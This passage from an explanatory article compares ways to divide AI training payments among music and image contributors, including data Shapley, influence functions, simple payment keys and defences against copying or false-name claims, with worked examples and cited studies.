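The calculation also depends on what v measures. If v is likelihood, contributors are paid more for making a particular song more probable, but a platform might care more about whether listeners enjoy the song or how much it earns. The table applies data Shapley to several measures. The figures for listener rating and revenue are invented, on the assumption that Ana and Ben shape the songs' style while Cleo's archive does more for their sound quality.

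| Measure of worth | Ana or Ben alone | Cleo alone | Ana and Ben | Cleo and one other | All three | Ana and Ben, each paid | Cleo paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood in bits | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 10 | $2.24 | $1.12 |
| Increase in likelihood, without the logarithm | 63 | 3 | 255 | 255 | 1,023 | $1.92 | $1.76 |
| Listener rating, in points above the baseline | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | $1.40 | $2.80 |
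| Revenue, if people play only songs rated 7 or more | $0 | $0 | $0 | $11.20 | $11.20 | $0.93 | $3.73 |

Cleo's payment more than triples between the top and bottom rows, though every row uses the same Shapley formula. The properties determine how to divide the payment only after someone has chosen a measure of worth.

Even switching from bits to plain likelihood changes the split, although both rank the models in the same order. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that this is a general problem. A company that only wants to choose the best model can use either scale, so its ordinary work gives it no reason to prefer one when it has to divide money.

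It is also hard to value models trained on very little data. A generator trained only on Cleo's archive might produce nothing but noise, so an analyst could reasonably count it as worthless. If the platform set the value of all three single-contributor models to zero and kept the other values in the top row, the contributors would be interchangeable and get $1.87 each. This assumption about models that nobody would release would raise Cleo's payment by 75 cents.

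Diehl and Wilson tested this kind of choice on standard datasets, treating each record as a contributor. In a credit dataset, changing how small groups count could move the typical record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some records' payments by fifteen times the average. These were ordinary prediction tasks with single records as contributors, so shares for a few large music catalogues could be more stable. Leave-one-out largely avoids the problem because it compares the full model only with models missing one contributor.

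The choice of test items can also change who gets paid. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, made small random changes to a model's test items but not to its training data. The Shapley values moved towards zero, and fewer of them were positive. The study used simple models that classify an item by its nearest neighbours, so the effect might be different in a music generator. If it were similar, a scheme that sets negative values to zero would pay fewer people after a slight change to the test items.

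The experiments on image generators use different measures. Lin and colleagues used image quality, demographic diversity and an aesthetic score in their three tests. When they measured diversity, the most valuable celebrities tended to belong to demographic groups that were less common in the data. Those celebrities might have earned little under a measure based on likelihood. *AME* (2026), a scheme that also credits the makers of the base model, uses visual similarity to the finished image. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) lists designing a reasonable measure for generative models as an unsolved problem.

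Revenue seems the most natural measure for a revenue pool, since it is what the contributors are dividing. Wang, Deng and colleagues themselves describe likelihood as a substitute for the unknown revenue that each group could have earned. But using revenue would mean guessing how many people would have played songs from a model that was never built. Likelihood is easier to calculate and harder to dispute, though less relevant.

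A platform could put likelihood in bits and revenue on the same scale and give them equal weight. Each person's payment would then be the average of their payments in the top and bottom rows, because Shapley values are linear. Ana and Ben would get $1.59 each and Cleo $2.43.

Diehl and Wilson argue that the Shapley properties make a split legitimate only if the people affected agree on how to define and score the alternatives. They also show that a biased analyst can often, with little extra effort, search a set of defensible measures for the one that most favours a chosen group. An AI company with a stake in one label would have an obvious reason to do this. Contributors would be safer if the contract fixed the measure, the test items and the treatment of small groups before anyone had calculated the payments.

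## Cheaper ways to estimate each contributor's share

Even after a contract defines what counts as worth, few AI companies will retrain their models for every group of contributors. Cheaper methods use the finished model, the sound of its output or a log of the recordings that went into it. These methods measure different things, so the same $5.60 can go to different people depending on which one is used.

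### Influence functions

Suppose a company gave one of Ana's recordings slightly more weight in training. The model's parameters would shift a little, and the shift would make a particular generated song slightly more or less likely. An influence function estimates this effect from the finished model, without retraining. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, write a training work's score as

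−∇f(song) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(work)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's error on the training work, and ∇f is the direction that raises the generated song's likelihood fastest. H, the Hessian, is a matrix describing how the total training error curves around the finished model. Its inverse turns the extra weight into a change in the parameters. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that reduces error. A recording scores highly if learning more from it would make the model more likely to generate the song.

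The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a music generator with 3.3 billion parameters it would contain more than 10¹⁹ numbers. Practical methods therefore avoid building the full matrix. GradDot drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients. TracIn adds up those products from several points during training. TRAK and LoGra compress the gradients first, which leaves a much smaller matrix to invert.

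MAGIC takes more computing but avoids most of the approximation. It works backwards through the whole training run to calculate how the weight of each training item affected the final model. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) released the first open-source version of MAGIC. It also released an open-source version of SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments instead. Both methods need copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders don't have these copies even for open models such as Llama and Qwen, because the developers release only the finished version.

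All these methods estimate what removing one work would do, so they have the same problem as leave-one-out when catalogues overlap. Even with a perfect influence function, Ana, Ben and Cleo would get $1.87 each. Overlap can also make the scores less accurate, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found with redundant documents in language models.

### Resembling a song and causing it

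A similarity method compares recordings without using the model. Software called an encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and credit goes to the training works whose numbers are closest to those of the generated song. Anyone who has the recordings can repeat the calculation.

But a song can resemble a recording that had no effect on it. If the model learned its soft piano style from Ana, a generated song may sound just as much like Ben, whose music is similar to hers. Cleo's archive may have taught the model to produce clean sound even if it doesn't resemble any particular song. Similarity scores also depend on which aspects of music the encoder captures, such as timbre or rhythm, as Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) point out in *ARIA*.

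Unlearning-based attribution uses the model itself. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) copy an image generator and train the copy to forget one generated picture. They also keep training the copy on the original images so that it doesn't forget everything else. Training stops when the copy is almost as bad at the generated picture as an untrained model would be. The researchers then compare the two models' errors on every training image and give the most credit to the images that the copy has become worse at.

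An image's score is the increase in its error divided by the sum of the old and new errors. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09.

This method, called MUCS, removes the output from the model and measures the effect on the training works. But a contributor seeking payment wants to know the reverse, how the output would change without her work. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish cause, although earlier experiments found that the two effects correlate. It also requires a new copy of the model for every output, which would be expensive for a service that generates millions of songs.

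### Logging what went in

A generator can avoid much of the guesswork if it uses identifiable recordings each time it makes a song. MixAudio, from the Seoul company Neutune, generates each part separately, such as guitar or piano, from a short reference recording instead of a text prompt. The recording sets the part's timbre and playing style. The user can also supply an existing mix for the new parts to fit. MixAudio logs these inputs, so the owner of the reference recording can be paid for the sound and the songwriter behind the mix for the harmony.

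A log proves that a recording was used as input, but not that it affected the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, tested for an effect by swapping inputs. When they replaced the reference recording, the timbre similarity between the generated part and the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 of a matching pair, while the harmony barely changed. Replacing the mix changed the harmony and left the timbre almost the same. In ACE-Step, an open model they used for comparison, replacing the mix had almost no effect. A similar log for ACE-Step would therefore credit songwriters whose music had hardly influenced the result.

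The researchers also searched for training music that MixAudio had reproduced without naming its owner in the log, and found one case among 994 generated parts. The search left out vocals, bass and drums, and three of the researchers served as the listeners. The results are encouraging, but Neutune was testing its own product and employs all but one of the researchers.

MixAudio's log also leaves out most of what the model learned in training. If a user picks Ana's guitar as the reference, Ana can get paid, but Cleo gets nothing, even if the model learned how a guitar sounds from her archive. An input log is a good basis for paying contributors whose work is used in a particular song, but the training payment would still need to be divided another way.

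A chatbot that looks up news articles before answering can keep a similar log. Paying for every retrieval would overpay some publishers, because the chatbot might retrieve ten articles and rely on one, or answer mostly from what it learned in training. The company can check an article's effect with little computation by removing it and asking the same question again, without retraining. With three articles, eight runs would cover every combination and give full Shapley shares, apart from random variation between answers.

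### How well the estimates predict retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which works like the test Lin and colleagues used for data Shapley. Researchers retrain a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and measure how likely it is to produce a given output. The score is the rank correlation between these likelihoods and the subsets' total attribution scores. A method scores 1 if it ranks the subsets perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

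Quirke and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models. The music results come from Deng and colleagues and from a published benchmark that Han, Panahi and Tatar use.

| Model | Method | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | MAGIC | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | SOURCE | 0.39 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | EK-FAC, an influence function | 0.26 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | TrackStar, an influence function for very large datasets | 0.18 |
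| Music Transformer, classical piano | LoGra | 0.35 |
| Music Transformer, classical piano | TRAK | 0.30–0.32 |
| Music Transformer, classical piano | TracIn | 0.15 |
| Music Transformer, classical piano | GradDot | 0.09 |
| Anticipatory Music Transformer, pop songs | LoGra | 0.41 |
| Anticipatory Music Transformer, pop songs | TRAK | 0.37 |
| Anticipatory Music Transformer, pop songs | Three similarity measures | 0.01–0.07 |

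Both music models generate notes rather than audio. Han, Panahi and Tatar consider the test infeasible for large audio generators because it requires so much retraining, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the methods would be on a system like Suno's.

Random variation in retraining may partly explain some of the low scores. Researchers often reduce this variation by averaging five or more runs, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026). It probably isn't the main problem in the GPT-2 test, because MAGIC predicted the same retrained models almost perfectly.

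MAGIC's result makes accurate attribution look much more achievable than the other rows in the table do. Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on the fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the 10% of training text with the highest scores raised the model's error 21 times as much as removing a random 10%. MAGIC can score many outputs together, so a company could run it once on a month's sample of songs instead of once per song. The company would still have to replay the training, and contributors would need an auditor with access to its records.

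Even a method with a perfect score on this test could lead to the wrong payments. The test checks order rather than amounts, and Zhang and colleagues found that two methods could rank creators similarly while giving them scores that differed by orders of magnitude. The test also checks only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example that would apply to a model that needs at least one of two pianists and at least one of two singers. All four musicians get the same score, so adding up scores predicts the same loss from removing both pianists as from removing one pianist and one singer, although only removing both pianists would break the model.

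For image generators, Serrà and colleagues used a different test. They generated 20 pictures, removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest for each one, and retrained the model from scratch. They then regenerated the pictures with the same random seeds and checked whether the pictures changed more than after a random removal. A score of 0.5 means no difference from random removal, and 1 means complete separation.

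| Training images | MUCS | Best influence method | Best similarity method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Artworks (ArtBench-10) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Captioned photographs (COCO) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Older unlearning methods scored between 0.51 and 0.64. On the captioned photographs, which Serrà and colleagues describe as the more complex dataset, simple similarity did as well as the influence methods. Similarity can therefore be a better guide than Deng and colleagues' music results suggest. These pictures were at most 64 pixels wide, and Serrà and colleagues, who work for Sony, were testing their own method.

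Serrà and colleagues also compared the images that each method ranked highest, and almost every pair of methods had at most 35% of them in common. A contributor who received nothing under one method could probably find another published method under which she would have been paid.

### Works that score highly for every song

Some training works get high influence scores for almost any output. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned two music generators, each in two sizes, on 30,000 ten-second clips and estimated every clip's influence on 480 outputs. They split each score into the clip's average over all outputs, a part shared by a group of outputs and a remainder specific to one output. These averages accounted for 65% of the variation in scores with TracIn on one model, but only 1.4% with a version of TRAK on another. Chance alone would give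 about 0.2%.

High averages at least partly reflect a real effect on the model. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of clips with the highest averages and trained again, outputs in general became less likely than after a random removal. They suggest that this part of the score is closer to a general payment for training than to a royalty on one song. A scheme could therefore use the averages to divide an upfront fee, and only the remainders to divide royalties.

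However, the remainders depend on how the analyst groups the outputs. When Han and colleagues switched from grouping by genre to grouping by similar scores, about half of the 50 highest-ranked clips for each output changed under GradDot and TracIn, and 22–36% changed under TRAK and LoGra. A contract would therefore have to specify the grouping in advance.

An auditor can also check, without retraining the model, whether a method's scores would send payment to the same works whatever the model generates. Han, Panahi and Tatar measure how similar the scores are from one output to the next, and nearly identical scores indicate this problem. In a test of four methods, this check ranked them in the same order as the linear datamodeling score did.

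Later training can also change the scores after contributors' work is in the model. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer's ordinary later training can lower authors' pay while the model keeps the value of their work.

### Deng and colleagues' royalty model

The revised version of *Computational Copyright* proposes a royalty system based on influence scores, called Generative Content ID. The name comes from YouTube's Content ID, which recognises copyrighted music in videos and lets the music's owner collect the revenue. An AI music service would pool its income, work out how much each generated song brought in, and divide that amount among the training works that influenced the song. A song's influence scores are the sum of the scores for its individual notes, so the service could also divide the revenue from a short clip.

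Deng and colleagues conclude that the system is feasible because its scores have a "reasonably high" correlation with retraining. That seems optimistic for a system that determines people's pay, because their best rank correlation, 0.41, accounts for only about 17% of the variation in ranks.

Deng and colleagues make a stronger case against paying by resemblance. In a listening study, people rated how similar pairs of generated and training pieces sounded. The most influential training pieces tended to sound more like the output, but so did some with strongly negative influence. Other pieces had high influence but low similarity, so paying by similarity would have given their creators little or nothing. When the researchers removed these "hidden influencers" and retrained the model, it became less likely to produce a given generated piece than after a random removal.

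The system still needs a rule for turning scores into money. Deng and colleagues simulated payments for 500 generated pieces from a model trained on 28,000 works. When only the most influential work earned money from each piece, the top 1% of works received 60% of the total. When the 500 most influential works split the payment for each piece equally, the top 1% received 2.6%. Weighting those 500 by rank, so that second place earned half as much as first and third place a third as much, raised the top 1%'s share to 10.8%.

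Rank weighting is especially risky when the scores are noisy. Ana and Ben are tied in the worked example, but a tiny error could put either of them first. Whoever came first would earn $3.05, the other would earn $1.53, and Cleo, in third, would earn $1.02. Ana's pay could double or halve because of a difference in scores that might disappear if the model were retrained.

### Equal shares, file counts and plays

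Simple keys avoid these calculations. Suppose Ana and Ben supplied 50 recordings each and Cleo supplied 900. The table shows how much of the $5.60 would go to the wrong people under each key if the correct split were the Shapley shares for likelihood or those for revenue.

| Key | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Misplaced, judged by likelihood | Misplaced, judged by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1.87 | $1.87 | $1.87 | $0.75 | $1.87 |
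| Number of recordings | $0.28 | $0.28 | $5.04 | $3.92 | $1.31 |
| Plays | $2.33 | $3.27 | $0 | $1.12 | $3.73 |

**Equal shares** are never the worst choice in this example, and they need only a list of contributors. But they ignore differences in size and reward anyone who registers under several names.

**File counts**, which Shutterstock's fund uses to divide its money, account for how much each person contributed and are easy to check against the dataset. But 900 near-identical recordings earn 18 times as much as 50 distinctive ones. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* warns that paying by volume can also encourage people to submit large amounts of AI-generated material.

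**Plays** are even easier to check, but Thurlow calls this key "convenient, unprincipled, and maybe even lazy". In the worked example, it isn't really a training payment, because Ana would end up with $9.33 and Ben with $13.07, the same amounts they would get if the platform counted each AI play as 0.375 of a human one and paid nothing for training.

Plays might be a better basis for dividing the money if the aim were to compensate musicians for lost income, because popular musicians have more to lose. Even then, plays would indicate a musician's earnings rather than the income she has lost to AI.

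### When a rough key is better

An estimate is worth using if it puts enough extra money in the right hands to justify its extra cost:

λ × P × (k − e) > C

P is the total payment, k is the fraction of it that goes to the wrong people under the rough key, and e is the fraction that does under the estimate. C is the extra cost of calculating the estimate, auditing it and settling disputes. λ is the most the scheme would spend to move one dollar to the right person. It should be well below 1, because a misdirected dollar still reaches a contributor, while a dollar spent on a dispute doesn't.

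Measured by likelihood, equal shares misplace about 13% of the $5.60. Suppose an estimate would reduce that to 5%, and the scheme would spend 25 cents to correct each misplaced dollar. The estimate would correct about 8% of the payment, so it would be worth spending about 2% of the payment on it. If four large rightsholders were sharing $100 million, that would be $2.1 million, which could pay for a careful calculation, but if a million musicians were sharing $5.6 million, it would be only about $117,000. If 1% of the musicians disputed their shares at a cost of $100 each, the disputes alone would cost $1 million.

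When e is larger than k, the rough key is better even if the estimate is free. This is likely for musicians whose contributions are much smaller than the random variation between training runs. A scheme could therefore estimate the shares of a few large catalogues and use a rough key to divide the money within each one.

A company can measure both errors by removing a sample of catalogues one at a time and retraining the model after each removal. Zhang and colleagues did this for 22 catalogues with an audio generator. EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the catalogue's true contribution rose for 6 of them, and scores from D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, did so for 3. Noise was high enough in their tests that a fixed fee was better for nearly all the creators. They used leave-one-out as their benchmark, so they didn't test whether either method handles overlapping catalogues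 fairly.

Zhang and colleagues also derive how much of a creator's pay should depend on such scores. Their royalty rate is

informativeness ÷ risk aversion

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Informativeness is how much a creator's true contribution rises, on average, when her score rises by one point. It is 0.5 if random error varies as much as the true contribution does. A musician who needs a steady income has higher risk aversion, so she gets a lower royalty rate and relies more on a fixed fee. In this model, a platform interested only in profit would pay fixed fees even if its scores were accurate, because it would otherwise have to compensate musicians for the risk. The royalty makes sense only if someone also values paying people according to what they contributed.

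A platform can use the same idea to combine a noisy estimate with a rough key. Suppose tests show that contributors whose estimated share is 10 percentage points above an equal share actually contribute only 2.5 points above it. If the estimate gives Ana 50% of the credit, the platform should move her only a quarter of the way from an equal share of 33.3% to 50%. She would get 37.5%, or $2.10, compared with $1.87 under equal shares and $2.80 if the platform used the estimate alone.

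The right choice could change quickly if methods as accurate as MAGIC become practical for large music generators. Thurlow warns that "proxies have a way of becoming permanent", so a contract that starts with a rough key should set an end date for that key and require a new retraining test before renewal.

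## Preventing payment for copied and machine-made training data

Attribution methods normally assume the training set is fixed. But when their scores determine pay, contributors can choose what to submit and how many names to submit it under. People who add nothing to the model can then be paid, even if data Shapley values are calculated exactly.

### One copy and one imitator

Suppose Ana registers an exact copy of her recordings under a second name. The copy adds nothing to the model, so the model's value stays at 10, but the calculation now has four contributors instead of three. Ana's combined value under both names rises from 4 to 4.67, and Ben's falls from 4 to 3.33. At 56 cents per point, Ana gets $2.61 instead of $2.24, and the extra 37 cents comes out of Ben's share.

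Ana gains because data Shapley divides the 4 points of overlap between her music and Ben's equally among all the names that could supply them. The 2 points that only her recordings add stay the same, so with m names she gets

2 + 4 × m ÷ (m + 1)

She gets 5 points with three names and 5.64 with ten. As she adds names, her total approaches 6, the value of a model trained only on her recordings, while Ben's value approaches 2. Cleo couldn't gain anything by adding names, because her recordings don't overlap with anyone else's.

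*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying data never lowers the copier's total payment under data Shapley if data has diminishing returns, meaning that a contributor never adds more value to a group after others join it than before. The first copy brings the largest gain.

Suppose Ana is honest, but a stranger called Dan prompts a generator for songs in Ben's style and submits the results. If these songs train the model exactly as well as Ben's recordings do, Dan and Ben get 2.33 points each and Ana falls to 3.33. Ben's payment drops from $2.24 to $1.31, and Dan earns $1.31 for songs that add nothing to the model's training beyond what Ben's recordings provide. The formula gives the same result as it does for copying. The only difference is who owns the extra account, so a ban on second accounts would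 stop Ana but not Dan.

### Rules that make copying unprofitable

One defence is to pay less for data that resembles other data. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, multiply each seller's Shapley value by

e^(−λ × total similarity to the other sellers' data)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is about 0.69, each exact copy on the market halves the payment, which is enough to make copying unprofitable.

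But the penalty also applies to honest sellers whose data is similar. In Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar's example, two sellers happen to have identical data. Without the penalty, data Shapley gives each half of the money. With the penalty at λ = 1, each gets about 18%, and 63% of the money goes unpaid.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out everything and remove the gain from copying. For example, if a fund pays out the whole sum for three identical datasets under three names, each must get a third, so anyone who owns two of them gets two-thirds. A training fund that removes this gain would have to decide who gets the unpaid remainder. Giving it to the AI company would be a mistake, because the company would then profit whenever its software rated two musicians as similar.

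*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) calls the similarity penalty a heuristic and instead changes the measure of each group's worth. Han and colleagues keep the measure of worth and change how much each group counts. They analyze the Banzhaf value, which gives every group of other contributors equal weight, and a "Robust Shapley" value, which gives less weight to small groups. A copied dataset looks most valuable in small groups because they are less likely to include the original.

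The table applies these rules to the worked example at 56 cents per point, leaving any remainder unpaid. The similarity penalty uses λ = 0.69, with an assumed similarity of 0.5 between Ana and Ben and zero between Cleo and everyone else.

| Rule | Ana or Ben, if nobody copies | Ana, with one copy | Ben, after Ana's copy | Ben, after Dan's imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | $2.24 | $2.61 | $1.87 | $1.31 |
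| Banzhaf value | $2.24 | $2.24 | $1.68 | $1.12 |
| Robust Shapley | $1.68 | $1.49 | $1.31 | $0.75 |
| Similarity penalty | $1.58 | $0.92 | $0.93 | $0.46 |
| Leave-one-out | $1.12 | $0 | $1.12 | $0 |

Data Shapley is now the only rule under which Ana gains from one copy. With more copies, she would lose money under the Banzhaf value too. Slightly altering the copies wouldn't help her much, because Han and colleagues show that the extra gain can't exceed what the alterations add to the model.

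None of these rules protects Ben from Dan, who earns the same as Ben in every row of the last column. Ben does worst under the rules that penalize copying most. With leave-one-out, Dan could reduce Ben's pay to zero while earning nothing himself, so someone could use this to harm a rival.

The Banzhaf value also no longer deters copying if the platform pays out the full $5.60. After Ana's copy, the scores add up to 9 instead of 10. Scaling the payments up to the full amount would give Ana $2.49, so copying would be profitable again.

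### Grouping works that are nearly identical

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes grouping near-identical works and removing the duplicates. The platform calculates Shapley values for the groups, then divides each group's payment among the names in it. Ana's two names would form one group worth 4 points, so she and Ben would each get $2.24 again.

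In a simulated classification task with eight data providers, one provider spread copies of its data over three names. It earned 1.74 times what it would have earned without the copies under ordinary data Shapley, and 0.96 times under the new method. The results were the same when it altered the copies slightly with random noise. A machine-made song in Ben's style but with a new tune would differ from his recordings much more than a noisy copy would, so software that catches noisy copies could easily miss it.

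Grouping can also make things worse when the software links honest contributors by mistake. Suppose it groups Ana and Ben because they sound alike. Their group is worth 8 points, and splitting its payment equally gives each of them $2.24, as before. But if Ana then registers a second name, she has two of the three names in the group and gets $2.99, more than she would with no protection. If the platform instead kept only one of their two catalogues to represent the group, the group would be worth only 6 points, and each of them would get $1.68 even if neither cheated.

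In Burnat and Davidson's tests, the copier's payment reached 2.46 times the honest amount when the software had a 40% chance of linking unrelated works. Dividing each group's money by the number of distinct works instead of the number of names more than halved the effect of the false links.

The right similarity threshold also varies with the type of data. The defence worked at thresholds of 0.90 and above for small photographs, but at 0.90 and below for news articles. With news articles, a threshold of 0.95 or higher still let the cheating provider earn up to 1.78 times what it would have earned honestly. A music platform would probably have to test thresholds separately for each genre, since two original techno tracks may be much more alike than two original folk songs.

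### Splitting data without copying it

In the same simulation, a provider that split its data among three names without duplicating any of it earned 1.61 times its honest payment despite the grouping. The software linked none of the pieces because no two were alike.

A provider can gain by splitting its data across several names because Shapley values assign credit to each piece needed to complete a set. If two providers' data is worth nothing separately and $1 together, each provider gets 50 cents. If one of them splits its data into two essential parts and submits them under separate names, each of the three names gets about 33 cents, so that provider gets about 67 cents in total. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to the submitted names and also prevent people from gaining by using several names.

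Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and show that it also increases the attacker's share, on average, when the benefit of adding more data of the same kind levels off. They propose calculating a Shapley value for each work and adding up the values for each owner. Ana's total then stays the same whether she registers her 50 recordings under one name or ten.

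An exact copy would still count as a new work, so this method needs something like Burnat and Davidson's grouping alongside it. It also requires many model evaluations. Even with Lee, Tang and colleagues' faster algorithm, the number of evaluations grows slightly faster than the number of works, so the method would be hard to use directly on a catalogue with millions of songs.

### Identity checks, registration dates and provenance

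Identity checks address both copying and splitting under false names. An imperfect check can be enough, because each new name earns less than the last. In the worked example, Ana's second name earns her 37 cents, her third 19 cents and her fourth 11 cents. If each extra name cost her 40 cents a month, she would have no reason to add any.

Honest people would also have to pay a fee per name, which would be hardest on those with small catalogues. At the 4 cents per photo that some Adobe contributors reported, a photographer with 200 pictures would get $8 a year. A $10 identity check would cost more than that, unless the platform paid for it.

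Dan would pass an identity check, so Ben needs evidence that his songs came first. A register of dated works could let the platform pay only the earliest of several near-identical recordings. Ben would get his $2.24 and Dan would get nothing, if the software matched Dan's songs to his. But the date shows only who registered first, so if Ben had played a song at concerts without registering it, Dan could record his own version and claim it.

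A rule that pays only the earliest work would also be unfair to musicians who sound alike but haven't copied each other. If it applied to style, Ana or Ben could lose all payment by registering second. The rule should therefore cover only near-copies of particular works. Ben should also have time to challenge Dan's claim before the platform pays anyone.

Provenance records, such as project files, raw camera images or a signed editing history, can show how someone made a work. They are easy to keep from now on, but many honest musicians no longer have the files for older recordings. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* notes that editing an image or taking a screenshot can remove some AI marks, so a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person made something.

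### AI images in Adobe Stock

Adobe has already paid people for training data made by other companies' AI models. Adobe Stock began formally accepting AI-generated images in late 2022. Contributors have to label them but don't have to say which tool they used. In April 2024, about 57 million images, or 14% of the library, were labelled as AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024). Adobe said about 5% of the images it used to train Firefly came from other AI tools.

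In June 2023, an Adobe employee told contributors that the public version of Firefly would not be trained on AI images. By September, Adobe had decided to include them, and another employee, Mat Hayward, wrote that they "enhance" the training data. Hayward also confirmed that some people who submitted AI images received the first Firefly bonus. One of them, Brian Penny, had submitted thousands of images, mostly made with Midjourney, and was surprised to be paid. He thought training on AI images was a bad idea.

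Adobe (2024) announced that the second bonus would also count AI content used for training, and its rules for the 2025 and 2026 bonuses include AI content.

Adobe hasn't published how much of the bonus money went to AI images. According to Hayward (2023), in *Announcing bonus payment for Adobe Firefly training*, the first bonus depended on each contributor's all-time number of approved images and the number of licences those images sold in a year, with more weight on licences. AI images made up about 2.5% of the library in May 2023, so their share of that bonus was probably small. In a reply to Hayward a year later, one contributor with more than 25,000 AI images reported getting $1. Adobe may not have trained on most of those images.

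AI images' potential share of the bonuses is much larger now. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by photographer Robert Kneschke, who found 313 million AI images and 342 million others in April 2025. Adobe disputes the AI percentage. By Kneschke's figures, the library had 8.5 million AI images two years earlier, and AI images made up well over 90% of its net growth over that period. Later bonuses mostly count recent work, so AI images could take a large part of them unless Adobe trains on few of the new AI images or those images sell badly.

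Adobe's efforts to limit the number of generated images seem to have hurt human photographers too. Many reported that Adobe was rejecting far more of their pictures, usually because the library already had similar content. One said their acceptance rate had fallen from 95% to 20% or less. In May 2025, Adobe also introduced upload limits based partly on past acceptance rates and sales. If Adobe rejects a photograph because the library already has thousands of generated images of the same subject, the photographer can lose both the sale and the training bonus.

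### Paying along a chain of models

Adobe paid a bonus to Penny, who uploaded the AI images, but nothing to the people whose pictures Midjourney had learned from. The alternative is to pass some of that payment back to the contributors whose work trained the model that generated the images.

Paying only the uploader is simple because the platform already has that person's account. It can also be reasonable if the uploader wrote careful prompts and chose a few good images out of hundreds, since that work may make the images more useful for training.

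But the rule creates a loophole. An AI company that owes money to contributors could use its old model to generate a training set for a new one. If payment stopped at whoever supplied the generated files, the company would owe the money to itself. People outside the company can do something similar on a small scale. Adobe Stock accepts images made by Firefly, so a user could earn a bonus for supplying them.

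How much passing money back would help human contributors depends on how much synthetic data the models use. Suppose human works directly earn a fraction h of the training payment for each new model, and the uploaders of synthetic works pass back a fraction r of what they receive. If every later model uses the same mix, the share that reaches people as human contributors settles at

h ÷ [1 − r × (1 − h)]

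| Share earned directly by human works | Uploaders keep everything | Uploaders pass back half | Uploaders pass back 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |

About 5% of the images in Firefly's training set came from AI. For a set like that, tracing the money back would hardly be worth the effort, but it would matter much more if half of the payment went to synthetic works.

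The platform would also have to trace each work to a model and its contributors, but there may be no usable list of contributors for a generator trained on pictures scraped from the internet. Errors also compound across steps. If 75% of the money goes to the right people at each attribution step, about 56% does after two steps. A practical compromise would be to trace payments back one generation when the contributors are known and put the rest of the money in a fund for human creators.

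*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the calculation so that a derived work can join a group only after its source. Dan's imitations would then always join after Ben's recordings, so they would add no value and earn nothing. If Dan had improved on Ben's work, he would be paid only for the improvement.

Requiring Ben to join before Dan has a side effect: Ben also becomes more likely to join before Ana. If every permitted order is equally likely, Ben comes before Ana in two-thirds of them. His value rises from 4, before Dan appeared, to 4.67, and Ana's falls to 3.33. Ben could therefore gain by registering an imitation of his own music.

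Burnat and Davidson suggest grouping close variants first and using the order of descent only between groups, which would remove this gain if the software recognised the imitation. They also point out that the method can't check whether a claimed line of descent is true, so Dan might claim that Ben had copied him. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) allows weighted claims and claims that form a loop, which could be useful if two musicians had remixed each other's work, but someone would still have to verify the claims.

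### What verified human work is worth

An AI company has little reason to pay more for human work unless that work trains models better than synthetic data does. The main argument for human data is model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* cites two 2023 papers on the problem. Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rarer parts of the original data. Bertrand and colleagues found that repeated training can remain stable if the first model is good enough and enough of the data is still real.

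Rare styles can disappear when synthetic data replaces human data instead of being added to it. Suppose 1 of 100 human songs is in a rare style, and a model generates each style as often as it appears in those songs. A set of 100 generated songs then has a 37% chance of containing none in the rare style. If it contains none and the next model learns only from that set, the style is permanently lost. If the 100 human songs stay in the training set, the style's share might fall to 1 in 200, but the next model can still learn it.

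Model collapse is therefore a strong reason to keep human data and a weaker reason to exclude synthetic data. Adobe wasn't necessarily wrong to train on AI images, especially since they were a small part of the training data and had passed moderation.

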